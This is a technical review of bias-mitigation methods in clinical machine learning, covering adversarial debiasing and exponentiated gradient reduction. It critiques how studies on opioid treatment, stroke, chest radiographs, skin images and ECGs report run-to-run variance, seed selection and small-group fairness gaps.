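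Most of the variation in the fairness gap between runs came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed that order and changed only the starting weights, the variation dropped sharply. The gap depended strongly on the most recent updates to the network's weights and could change a lot from one pass through the data to the next. Predictions for under-represented groups were the most volatile.

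Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same model, because the software can carry out the same calculation in slightly different ways. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* covers 22 mitigation techniques and reports differences of up to 12.6% in fairness measures between runs with identical seeds, data and hardware. The predictor and the adversary have opposing goals, which can add to this variation. In the diabetes study, the standard deviation of overall recall was 0.093 for the adversarial model and 0.069 for logistic regression, although five seeds are too few to measure that difference well.

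A confidence interval from a single run leaves out the variation between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from one run. That ratio may not carry over to clinical tables, but a single-run interval leaves out the same variation there.

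### The best of 100 seeds

*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a classifier that separates Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment in 757 research volunteers. Because adversarial debiasing is sensitive to its starting weights, the researchers trained the model with each seed from 0 to 99 and kept the one from seed 49, which had "the most favorable combination of predictive performance and fairness metrics". They report no average or spread for the other 99 seeds.

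Choosing the best of many runs overstates the gain even when the method does nothing. Suppose that an average run leaves a 10-point gap, the same as the ordinary model's, and that the measured gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten is 1.5 below and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. The best of 100 runs would then have an expected gap of

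$$10 - 2.5 \times 4 = 0 \text{ points}.$$

How much of this improvement carries over to new patients depends on why the runs differ. If a share $\rho$ of the variation reflects lasting differences between the models, the selected model's expected gap among new patients is $10 - 10\rho$ points. The gap would be 5 points if half the variation is lasting, and 10 points if all of it comes from the particular patients used to select the model.

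Clinical data suggest that $\rho$ can be very small. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) used 1,000 pairs of seeds to train models on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston. The models predicted death in hospital and 25 medical conditions, without any fairness method. Seeds with nearly the same overall AUROC had very different gaps between groups. For most tasks, a seed's fairness on the validation patients had little or no correlation with its fairness on the test patients, so picking the fairest seed did not reliably help. Small groups were a large part of the reason. The test set for predicting death included only 49 Asian and 84 Hispanic patients, and when Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, results for the larger groups became about as variable as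 those for the smallest.

The Alzheimer's researchers used one 70/30 split and don't state which patients they used to compare the seeds. If they used the test patients, the reported results are biased in the way the calculation describes. If they used only training patients, the test results are a fair estimate for seed 49, but they don't show what a typical run would achieve.

The split leaves about 47 test patients with Alzheimer's disease, roughly 20 women and 27 men. The chosen model had a balanced accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary logistic regression and 88.3% for an ordinary random forest. Classifying one more Alzheimer's patient correctly would add about 1.1 points, so three or four patients could account for the model's whole advantage over logistic regression.

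The fairness of the best of the 100 runs depends on the measure. It flagged women and men at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points, but its true positive rate was 16.5 points lower for women. With ordinary logistic regression, the true positive rates differed by 3.6 points. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 20 points, so the adversary may not have widened this gap. But even this run provides no evidence that the adversary made the model miss disease less often in women relative to men.

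Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They used Fairlearn to train models to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women on ten random splits of two lending datasets. On Boston mortgage data, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of the other three model types. Its best split had a gap of 6.7 points, smaller than the best of any other type, so picking the best of ten splits would make the model type that was least fair on average look like the fairest. On German credit data, the average gap was 9.2 points and the smallest was 0.8.

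### A 95% improvement in breast cancer diagnosis

*Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare* (Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial debiasing improved fairness by 95% in breast cancer diagnosis without reducing accuracy. The abstract gives only this percentage and omits the starting gap, sample size and number of runs. A fall from 20 percentage points to 1 is a 95% improvement, and so is a fall from 2 points to 0.1. The second change would be far too small to measure with 1,000 cases in each group. It would also explain why accuracy didn't suffer, since removing a small gap means changing few decisions.

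A large relative improvement can arise by chance when researchers compare many methods. Suppose there is no real gap, and the measured gaps before and after debiasing are independent draws from the same bell curve. The second gap will be at least 95% smaller than the first about 3% of the time. With 30 independent combinations of classifier, fairness method and measure, the chance of at least one such result is 62%. Real comparisons share test patients, so they aren't independent, but testing more combinations still makes a chance result more likely.

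Dehghani and colleagues compared a wide range of methods on three diseases. Reweighing did best for stroke, with a 41% improvement, and a method that changes uncertain decisions after training did best for Alzheimer's disease, with nearly 50%. The best method may have differed because the datasets differ, or by chance. *FairHealthGrid* (Paiva, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) searched a grid of models and methods on three healthcare datasets and also found that results varied greatly between applications. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence until it is reproduced in repeated runs on new patients.

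### One run on intensive-care records

In *Analyzing the Trade-off Between Fairness and Model Performance in Supervised Learning*, Silva and Berton tested Fairlearn's adversarial learner on MIMIC-III. They used 24 laboratory values to predict three diagnoses, with one 80/20 split and one seed. For heart failure, the gap in true positive rates shrank by 92.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 74%. For coronary artery disease, the gap widened by 34.8%.

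These percentages are also relative changes. The results for a different method imply that the ordinary network had a gap of about 12 points between the sexes for heart failure. If the 92.4% refers to that gap, the adversary reduced it to about 1 point. For coronary artery disease, a 34.8% increase could mean a rise from 1 point to 1.3 or from 10 points to 13.5.

The loss of nearly 12 points of accuracy under adversarial debiasing is less likely to be noise, though it may reflect one badly trained model. Adjusting the same network's decisions after training reduced the heart-failure gap by 96.6% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Repeating the adversarial training with more random seeds would show whether such a large loss is typical.

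It is also unclear whether Silva and Berton balanced the diagnoses before or after splitting the data. They balanced them by adding artificial patients whose values fall between those of similar real ones, and by removing patients whose diagnosis differed from their neighbours'. They state in one place that they resampled only the training data, and in another that they split the data after balancing. If they balanced first, the training set could contain near-copies of test patients, the test set would lack some of the hardest cases, and every accuracy figure would be too high.

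### What a trustworthy report would include

A reader could judge a claim about adversarial debiasing much more easily if the report included:

- the number of test patients with and without the outcome in each group, and how many of them each model flagged, as the diabetes researchers provide;
- each group's rates and the gap before and after debiasing, in percentage points, alongside any relative improvement;
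- results for the same network with the adversary switched off, using the same splits and seeds;
- the rule for choosing settings and seeds, which the researchers fix in advance and apply to validation patients, leaving the test patients for one final evaluation;
- results from every run, including the mean and standard deviation of the run-by-run change and the number of runs in which the gap widened;
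- uncertainty intervals that cover both the choice of test patients and the randomness of training, with a correction for small groups.

Black and colleagues also recommend that developers document every analysis and register their fairness tests beforehand. For networks that require too much compute to train many times, Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring how much the gap varies over the later passes of a single run. In their experiments, this approximated the variation between runs, but that would need to be checked for adversarial training with a few full runs.

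It also helps to measure how much results vary when nothing relevant has changed. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instability Floors* for language-model agents that recommend clinical actions. When they reran identical cases, the action differed in 8.7% of pairs, and in 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. They warn that a difference no larger than this variation between reruns isn't evidence of fairness, because noise may hide a real effect. The equivalent for adversarial debiasing is to retrain the network without the adversary on several seeds and measure how much its fairness gap varies before attributing any change to the adversary.

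More random seeds give a clearer estimate of the average effect of training, but they can't make up for a shortage of patients. A thousand runs on the main diabetes split would still measure recall in women over 50 on the same nine cases.

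## The reductions method on treatment, stroke and emergency records

Several clinical studies have tested exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) without comparing it to adversarial debiasing. The most informative is Wang and colleagues' study of opioid treatment, which has enough records (366,825) to measure racial gaps to within a percentage point or two. EGR removed most of the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients, but partly by producing more false positives among White patients. Results on smaller datasets are much harder to interpret.

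### Dropping out of opioid treatment

The records cover adults in the United States who left outpatient treatment between 2015 and 2019 and whose treatment plan included methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. Each record is a treatment episode, so one person can appear several times. The models used 25 facts recorded at admission to predict whether the patient would drop out (54% did) and whether treatment would last more than 180 days (39% did). Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on 70% of the records, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds. They applied EGR to all but the neural network.

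These models are weak, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69. Black patients dropped out more often than White patients (60% against 53%), but the gap in the models' false positive rates was much larger, at 25 to 30 points. A weak model gives many patients a risk close to the threshold, so a modest difference in average scores puts far more of one group above it. Leaving race, ethnicity and age out of the inputs barely changed overall performance, but the gaps between groups remained.

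The table shows the Black-White gap in false positive rates for dropping out, in percentage points:

| Model | Ordinary | EGR | Reweighing | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 26.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | not run | 4.3 | 19.9 |

Each test set has about 6,900 episodes of Black patients who did not drop out, so the margin of error for a single run is roughly 1.3 points. The 1.1-point gap could therefore be zero, but the gaps of 4.5 and 4.9 points are probably real.

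EGR has no clear advantage here over reweighing, which needs only one training run. EGR's results also varied more between runs with the tree-based models. For the random forest, the ratio of the lower false positive rate to the higher one averaged 0.91 with EGR (standard deviation 0.07) and 0.88 with reweighing (standard deviation 0.01).

Group thresholds did best, except on the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving a threshold changes few predictions. But as they note, the method can also choose at random between thresholds, which should equalize the rates however the scores are distributed. A mistake in how they applied the method to the network seems at least as likely an explanation.

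### Who got the false alarms

A gap can close from either side. Wang and colleagues publish both the difference between the two false positive rates and their ratio, and together these determine the rates. If the higher rate is $h$, the gap is $g$ and the ratio is $r$, then

$$h = \frac{g}{1-r}.$$

For the ordinary logistic regression, $g$ is 29.67 points and $r$ is 0.5444, so the rate is about 65% for Black patients and 35% for White patients. The same calculation gives approximate rates for the other models:

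| Model | White, ordinary | Black, ordinary | Both groups, EGR | Both groups, reweighing | Both groups, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 35% | 65% | 50–51% | 41–42% | 49–50% |
| Random forest | 28% | 54% | 50–55% | 32–36% | 38–41% |
| Boosted trees | 30% | 57% | 52–56% | 34–37% | 37–38% |

With EGR applied to logistic regression, the two groups' rates met roughly halfway between their starting values. With the tree-based models, the Black rate hardly moved and the White rate rose by more than 20 points. Wang and colleagues likewise note that all three methods often narrowed a gap by worsening the false positive rate for one group, and sometimes for both.

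The tree estimates are somewhat uncertain because they combine averages over ten runs that differed a good deal. Wang and colleagues also say that with boosted trees the methods lowered the average false positive rate across groups that combine race with age or ethnicity. That seems unlikely for EGR if both racial groups ended up above 50%.

A higher flag rate also means more dropouts found, so false alarms are only half of the account. Suppose each group's scores form two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimates for Singapore. EGR's logistic regression would then find about 71% of dropouts in both groups, where the ordinary model found 57% among White patients and 82% among Black patients. Applied to the whole cohort, the changes would be roughly:

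| | Change in false alarms | Change in dropouts found |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | +21,000 | +23,000 |
| Black patients | −3,300 | −3,900 |

Overall accuracy would stay at about 61%, because these changes nearly cancel out. Whether they are an improvement depends on what happens to patients who are flagged. If they get needless monitoring, Black patients benefit from having fewer false alarms. If they get phone calls, transport and counselling, EGR takes that help away from thousands of Black patients who go on to drop out.

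Wang and colleagues counted only voluntary departures as dropping out. Their negative class therefore includes patients who were expelled by a clinic, went to prison or died, as well as those who completed treatment. If a model flags a patient from any of the first three groups, that counts as a false positive even though the treatment failed.

### What the corrections cost overall

Wang and colleagues' overall performance figures for the other two methods are consistent with plain accuracy. In predicting dropout, reweighing by race scored 60.6% with logistic regression, 62.2% with the random forest and 62.5% with boosted trees. The error rates above imply 61.1%, 62.3% and 62.6% for the ordinary models, so reweighing lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Group thresholds lowered it by a little under a point at most.

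Group thresholds appear to reduce accuracy much more when the model predicts stays beyond 180 days. Their accuracy was between 59.6% and 62.8%, compared with 64% to 66% for reweighing. Predicting that nobody would stay that long would have been right 61.4% of the time. But most of this loss probably comes from flagging more patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to fairness itself. The ordinary models wrongly flagged about 11% of White and 25% of Black patients, whereas group thresholds wrongly flagged about 40% of both. Flagging so many more patients also finds many more of those who stay, but this adds little to accuracy because most patients leave earlier.

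EGR did better on this second outcome, which provides the clearest evidence in the study that the extra training runs are worthwhile. It cut the racial gap in false positive rates from between 13 and 15 points to 1.2 with logistic regression, 0.4 with the random forest and 0.8 with boosted trees. Both groups ended up with rates of about 14%. Reweighing left gaps of 5.7 and 5.0 points with the two tree-based models. The two methods differed more on true positive rates. With the random forest, the lower group's rate was 97% of the higher group's under EGR and only 75% under reweighing.

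EGR's operating point here was close to reweighing's, so its overall accuracy was probably similar too.

The widest gaps were between age groups. The ordinary models' false positive rates for staying beyond 180 days were 33 to 46 points higher for patients over 55 than for younger ones, and EGR reduced this gap to 2 to 3 points. That comparison treats everyone under 55 as one group, however, and across all three age bands the lowest false positive rate was still 16% to 18% below the highest. Reweighing was less dependable on age. For dropping out, it widened the gap from 5.3 to 7.5 points with boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 with the neural network, although Wang and colleagues describe these changes as reductions.

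### Hospital stays in Wales

The comparison between EGR and group thresholds is much less conclusive when groups are small. In *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025) used 62,243 hospital admissions of 9,618 Welsh patients. They trained separate random forests for men and women to predict stays of four days or more, and measured the range of false negative rates (the share of long stays missed) across ethnic groups.

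For men, the ordinary model missed 19.5% of long stays in the Asian group and 33.3% in the "Other" group, a false negative range of 13.8 points. EGR narrowed this range by 9 points but didn't improve the ranges for false positive rates or balanced accuracy. It achieved no similar improvement for women. Group thresholds narrowed men's false positive range by 7.4 points but widened their false negative range by 1.7. For women, they narrowed the false negative range by 3.6 points but widened the false positive range by 9.8. Abakasanga and colleagues conclude that group thresholds worked better overall.

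The numbers are too small to support a ranking. The "Other" group made up 0.19% of women's admissions, and about 30% of those were long stays, which leaves roughly nine long stays in the test half of the data. The reported false negative rate of 11.1% is one in nine. One more missed stay would have doubled the rate, a change almost as large as the whole range across women's ethnic groups.

The constraint was also loose. Abakasanga and colleagues set EGR to keep the range of false negative rates within 20 points, and the ordinary models already met that limit on the test patients. If they also met it in training, EGR had nothing to correct, and the 9-point improvement for men could easily be due to chance.

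### Twelve techniques on simulated and real stroke data

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built a toolkit that runs twelve fairness techniques, alone and in combination, on seven types of model. EGR is one of the five techniques that act during training. They tested the toolkit first on simulated patients and then on real ones, and got nearly opposite results.

| | Simulated, one technique | Simulated, combined | Stroke data, one technique | Stroke data, combined |
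|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in equalized-odds gap | −0.018 | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in demographic parity gap | −0.015 | −0.029 | +0.061 | +0.159 |
| Average change in AUROC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.004 | −0.021 | −0.015 | −0.026 |

On the simulated data, single techniques narrowed the gaps slightly with almost no loss of accuracy. On the stroke data, they usually widened them. Only 22.3% of single-technique runs and 26.2% of combinations reduced the equalized-odds gap.

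Neither percentage is a success rate for EGR, for which Souligne and colleagues publish no separate result. None of the eleven configurations they list as best includes it. If every technique had the same number of runs, EGR would account for a twelfth of them (8.3%), so the 22.3% would be possible whether EGR succeeded in all of its runs or in none.

The real task was to predict which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. The 11,160 patients come from All of Us, a US research programme, and the groups combined race (Black or White) with sex. Several things could explain why the simulations were such a poor guide:

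- **The simulated problems came with a known remedy.** Souligne and colleagues built each dataset around one kind of bias that a particular technique should correct, such as wrong labels near the decision boundary for a technique that changes those labels. Nobody knows which biases the stroke records contain. None of the simulated scenarios they describe was designed for EGR, so even the good results say little about it.
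- **The test patients differed from the training patients.** The training data came from six states in 2018 and 2019, and the test data from five other states in 2020 and 2021. Between the two, the share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28% and the stroke rate from 7% to 15%. EGR's guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones, and the other techniques that learn from the training data have much the same weakness.
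- **There were few strokes to measure.** The test set had about 353, of which perhaps 100 were among Black patients. If a model found half the strokes in every group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.12 between the highest and lowest true positive rates. The ordinary random forest started with a gap of 0.063, so it had little room for measurable improvement.

Noise alone can't explain these results. If the techniques had no effect, about half the runs should have narrowed the gap by chance. Only 22% did, and the gap widened by 0.072 on average, which suggests that many of the techniques harmed fairness for these patients.

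Part of the harm may come from flagging more people. When a model finds few strokes in any group, the true positive rates are all low and therefore close together. Raising them from 5% and 8% to 45% and 60%, for example, would widen the gap from 3 points to 15, even though both groups would be better off. Souligne and colleagues don't give the rates for each group, so this is a guess.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. The ordinary decision tree has an equalized-odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. A gap that large in true positive rates would require the model to find every stroke in one group and none in another, which is hard to believe with dozens of strokes in each. The support vector machine, another standard classifier, has a gap of 0.174 in its ordinary form according to one table, but the improvement reported in another table implies 0.500. Its best combination reached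 0.138, so the improvement was either 0.036 or 0.362.

### Groups that combine race, sex and age

A model can treat each race equally and each sex equally and still treat some combinations badly. Suppose four groups of equal size have these flag rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| White patients | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

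Separate constraints on race and sex would already be met here, so they would correct nothing. EGR can handle the problem if the developer defines each combination of race and sex as its own group, but ten groups need 20 constraints for demographic parity and 40 for equalized odds, and each group has fewer patients. This approach worked for Liu and colleagues' ten groups of emergency patients in Boston.

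The other large study of intersecting groups in emergency care, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, lists EGR among the available algorithms but doesn't test it. The researchers used one method that recalibrates the scores after training and another that searches for a balance between accuracy and missed admissions, so the small losses of AUROC they found aren't evidence about EGR. Intersecting groups quickly become small in their data. At Boston Children's Hospital, 35 of 22,222 visits were by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander children, and six of those ended in admission.

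*Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, by Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues, ran EGR on intersecting groups, both alone and with other steps. It used records of 376,357 members of a healthcare organization in Ireland. The model predicted which members would express dissatisfaction, as a measure of how they saw their insurance coverage, rather than a clinical outcome. But even the smallest of the ten groups, which combined race, sex and age, had 9,217 members.

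Kennedy and colleagues tested three steps in every combination. The first changes the input features to make their distributions more similar across groups. The second is EGR, with boosted trees as the base learner and the sensitive attributes left out of the inputs. The third is Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts decisions after training to equalize the error rates.

The table's first column shows how far nine groups differ, on average, from White men aged 65 or over, ignoring sign. Each group's difference is the average of its TPR and FPR differences. The second column is the rate of favourable predictions for Asian men aged 65 or over divided by the rate for White men of that age. These Asian men were the group treated worst at the outset.

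| Steps | Average difference in error rates | Ratio for Asian men 65+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Features changed | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| EGR | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Decisions adjusted | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Features changed, then EGR | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| EGR, then decisions adjusted | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Features changed, then decisions adjusted | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.78 |

In Kennedy and colleagues' results, EGR produced nearly all of the improvement. Adjusting the decisions afterwards added almost nothing, and changing the features first made the outcome for older Asian men worse than EGR alone did. These results don't support their conclusion that several steps together work better than one.

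The last step failed when used by itself, which is odd because its whole purpose is to equalize error rates. It probably failed because Kennedy and colleagues treated White men over 65 as one group and everyone else as the other. The method would then match the first group's error rates to the average of the second, which could leave large differences within the second group. EGR is not limited to two groups.

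The loss of accuracy is less certain than the gain in fairness. Kennedy and colleagues report that EGR kept 93% of the ordinary model's F1 score, a measure that combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Average AUROC across the nine groups fell from 0.67 to 0.63, but the EGR figure may again have been calculated from shares of votes rather than from risks.

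But Kennedy and colleagues calculated F1 after choosing a separate threshold for each group, and the fairness figures evidently come from different decisions. In the fairness figures, the nine groups' true positive rates under EGR lie within about 11 points of one another. In the performance figures, they range from 34% for Black women over 65 to 62% for White women under 65, a spread of 28 points. The ordinary model's spread, measured the same way, was only 10 points. The 93% therefore describes decisions that are less equal than the ordinary model's. Tuning new thresholds on top of EGR can change the gaps between groups, so they have to be measured again.

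## Medical images and heart recordings

Nearly all the evidence on medical images and electrocardiograms (ECGs) concerns adversarial debiasing. In studies from 2026, it narrowed some fairness gaps, usually with little loss of AUROC, but the results varied between datasets. Simpler changes, such as randomly altering the training images, often worked at least as well.

### Why most studies use an adversary

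A deep network's internal representation of an image often reveals characteristics of the patient, such as sex. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks recognized a patient's sex from a chest radiograph with high accuracy. A diagnostic network can then use sex as a shortcut, which is a pattern that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

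An adversary is easy to attach to such features. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) attaches one to networks that outline structures in an image. The adversary is a small three-layer network that receives the averaged features through a gradient reversal layer and predicts the patient's gender. The review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* found that 24 of 43 studies used methods that act during training.

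Adding an adversary increases training time modestly. Naeem (2026), in *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, trained an ordinary ECG network in about 3.5 hours and the same network with an adversary in 4.2. Fairlearn allows EGR up to 50 training rounds by default, and at 3.5 hours each, all 50 would take more than a week.

No published imaging study appears to use EGR. The closest is *FairALM* (2020), which also uses Lagrange multipliers to enforce fairness constraints. It aimed to reduce differences between sites in pooled medical images. Software is another obstacle. *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* cites Fairlearn's limited support for deep learning as the reason for its custom penalty.

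A developer could avoid most of the training time by freezing the network and applying EGR only to a simple classifier on top, which retrains in seconds. But this can't improve the network's features if they are poor for one group. Retraining the whole network instead risks overfitting. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that large networks overfit to fairness objectives on medical diagnosis and face recognition data.

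### Pneumonia on chest radiographs

Haupt and colleagues trained a standard image network to detect pneumonia, using a public set of 26,684 chest radiographs. They compared it with versions that added balanced sampling, a gradient-reversal adversary that predicted the patient's sex, or both. With balanced sampling, every training batch contained equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. They trained each version with five random seeds and averaged the predictions.

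The test set had 250 images with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. The ordinary network ranked men's images better than women's:

| | AUROC for men minus AUROC for women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.045 | 0.002 to 0.091 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.027 | −0.018 to 0.073 |
| Adversary | 0.003 | −0.044 to 0.049 |
| Both | 0.026 | −0.018 to 0.069 |

Haupt and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the adversary. The result with the adversary alone supports this, but adding the adversary to balanced sampling narrowed the gap only from 0.027 to 0.026. The intervals are also too wide to rank the three versions with confidence.

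Overall AUROC was 0.859 for the ordinary network and 0.864 for the combination, so there was no sign of an accuracy cost. The errors at each model's chosen threshold were:

| | Men, ordinary | Men, both changes | Women, ordinary | Women, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases found, of 250 | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The difference in false alarms between men and women fell from 18 to 6, but two thirds of that drop came from eight more false alarms among men. The combination also detected ten more cases among men but only one more among women. As a result, the gap in true positive rates grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points, while the gap in false positive rates fell from 7.2 to 2.4. The averaged equalized-odds gap barely changed, from 4.6 points to 4.0. These counts are for the combination, so they don't show the effect of the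 adversary alone.

To look for shortcuts, Haupt and colleagues mapped which parts of each image most influenced the ordinary network. On average, 64.7% of the mapped influence was inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women. The lowest figure, 42.0%, was for women for whom the network raised a false alarm. Breast tissue or image borders might explain this, but the researchers didn't test this by masking those regions. Such maps are also imprecise, so the percentages are only weak evidence that the network used shortcuts.

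### Gradient reversal compared with a fairness penalty

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) compared an adversary and a fairness penalty on two tasks. The first was to recognize malignant skin lesions in the DDI dataset, with three skin-type groups. The second was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest radiographs, with three age groups. A frozen network trained on everyday photographs supplied the features for both.

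They used four classifiers: a support vector machine, a small neural network and two quantum classifiers simulated on an ordinary computer. The penalty grew when patients with the same true outcome received different average risks in different groups. Fairness was measured as the highest group AUROC minus the lowest. Averaged over the eight combinations of classifier and task, the results were:

| | Gradient reversal | Equalized-odds penalty | Both |
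|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in AUROC | −0.005 | −0.015 | +0.005 |
| Average change in the AUROC gap | −0.061 | −0.024 | −0.025 |
| Combinations where the gap narrowed | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Narrowed, with at most 0.02 of AUROC lost | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Gradient reversal narrowed the gap most on average, but almost entirely on the skin images. The average reduction was 0.104 for skin type and 0.018 for age. The small neural network, the classifier most like those in other studies, followed the same pattern. Its skin-type gap fell by 0.067 and its AUROC rose by 0.005. Its age gap fell by 0.003, and its AUROC fell by 0.021.

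The comparison somewhat disadvantages the penalty because it targets differences in predicted risk, not in AUROC. Chance also strongly affects the results. DDI has 656 images, so a test set of one fifth contains only about ten malignant lesions in each of the lightest and darkest skin groups. In a single split, the margin of error on either group's AUROC is nearly 0.2. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but changes of a few hundredths still mean little.

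The smallest gap in the skin experiment is probably a case of levelling down. Gradient reversal reduced one quantum classifier's gap from 0.159 to 0.011, but its overall AUROC also fell, from 0.737 to 0.695. If all three skin groups ended up within 0.011 of one another, AUROC for the lightest group probably fell from 0.840 to around 0.70. Franco and colleagues did not measure group AUROCs after debiasing, so they could not confirm this. They accept a smaller gap only if overall AUROC falls by no more than 0.02, which excludes this model.

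EVA-X, a stronger model built specifically for chest radiographs, improved performance for the youngest patients more than any of the fairness methods did. The ordinary small network had an AUROC of 0.648 for patients up to 40 and 0.852 for those aged 41 to 60, while EVA-X had 0.945 and 0.934. The gap across all three age groups was 0.038 for EVA-X and at least 0.183 for every debiased classifier.

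### Skin images with equal tuning

Zong and colleagues' 2023 MEDFAIR benchmark was an early attempt to compare bias mitigation methods for medical images on equal terms. According to *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* (Rocha and Krohling, 2026), the leading methods in the benchmark did not make models substantially fairer than ordinary training did.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, made a similar comparison with more tuning. They tuned every method, including ordinary training, on every dataset and averaged five runs. Two of their seven datasets are medical, and both concern malignant skin lesions. HAM10000 has about 10,000 images, grouped by the patient's age, and Fitz17k has about 17,000, grouped by light or dark skin. The benchmark includes LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues,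 but not the reductions method.

In the table, "random augmentation" means altering the training images at random, and "fairness penalty" refers to a method called GapReg. A perfect equalized-odds score is 100.

| | Ordinary | LAFTR | Random augmentation | Fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HAM10000:** AUROC | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| AUROC, worse-served group | 0.847 | 0.817 | 0.847 | 0.826 |
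| Equalized-odds score | 86.8 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 98.2 |
| **Fitz17k:** AUROC | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.896 |
| AUROC, worse-served group | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| Equalized-odds score | 94.9 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 95.5 |

On HAM10000, LAFTR brought the two age groups' error rates closer together but lowered AUROC in both groups. On Fitz17k, it raised AUROC in both skin groups, while the equalized-odds score fell slightly. Across all seven datasets, LAFTR improved performance for both groups on three and worsened it for both on one. On the other three, it improved performance for the better-served group and worsened it for the other group.

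Random augmentation was more dependable and needed no information about the patient's group. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) also report in *Drop the shortcuts* that augmentation improved fairness and made race and other demographics harder to detect from medical images. A hospital could therefore try augmentation before adversarial debiasing.

Very high fairness scores can be misleading. OxonFair, a method that adjusts a trained model's decisions, scored over 99 on HAM10000 for both equalized odds and demographic parity, with an AUROC of 0.885. Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem shows that decisions that nearly satisfy both criteria carry little information when base rates differ. If each score is 100 minus the gap between groups in percentage points, and malignancy is 10 points more common in older patients, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most about 21 points.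 The model may be flagging almost nobody, and an AUROC computed from the model's output scores wouldn't show this.

Rocha and Krohling tested an adversary in a different position. They combined an image network's predictions with clinical data, compressed the result, and trained an adversary to guess the sensitive attributes from the compressed representation. On their main dataset, with a neural network as the final classifier, the gap in flag rates between the sexes grew from 9.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Balanced accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.835 compared with 0.837.

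This is weak evidence against adversarial debiasing because the adversary's weight was only 0.003, near the bottom of the range searched (0.001 to 1). The researchers chose the settings to optimize performance, which tends to favour an adversary too weak to have much effect. Adjusting the decisions after training cut the gap to 0.2 points and lowered balanced accuracy to 0.818.

### Heart recordings

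Naeem used 21,507 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs, in five broad categories such as heart attack and conduction problems. The study's own model, DA-GAT-v2, takes the patient's age and sex as inputs and has a fairness penalty. One of the baselines was adversarial debiasing, which added gradient reversal to ResNet-50, a standard deep network. Naeem also trained ResNet-50 without an adversary.

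The gap below is the largest difference between men and women in either the true or the false positive rate, across all five categories.

| | F1 | AUROC | Gap | F1, men | F1, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.832 | 0.941 | 0.213 | 0.899 | 0.761 |
| ResNet-50 with adversary | 0.813 | 0.929 | 0.092 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-50 with reweighting | 0.829 | 0.940 | 0.123 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
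| DA-GAT-v2 | 0.895 | 0.976 | 0.042 | 0.903 | 0.887 |

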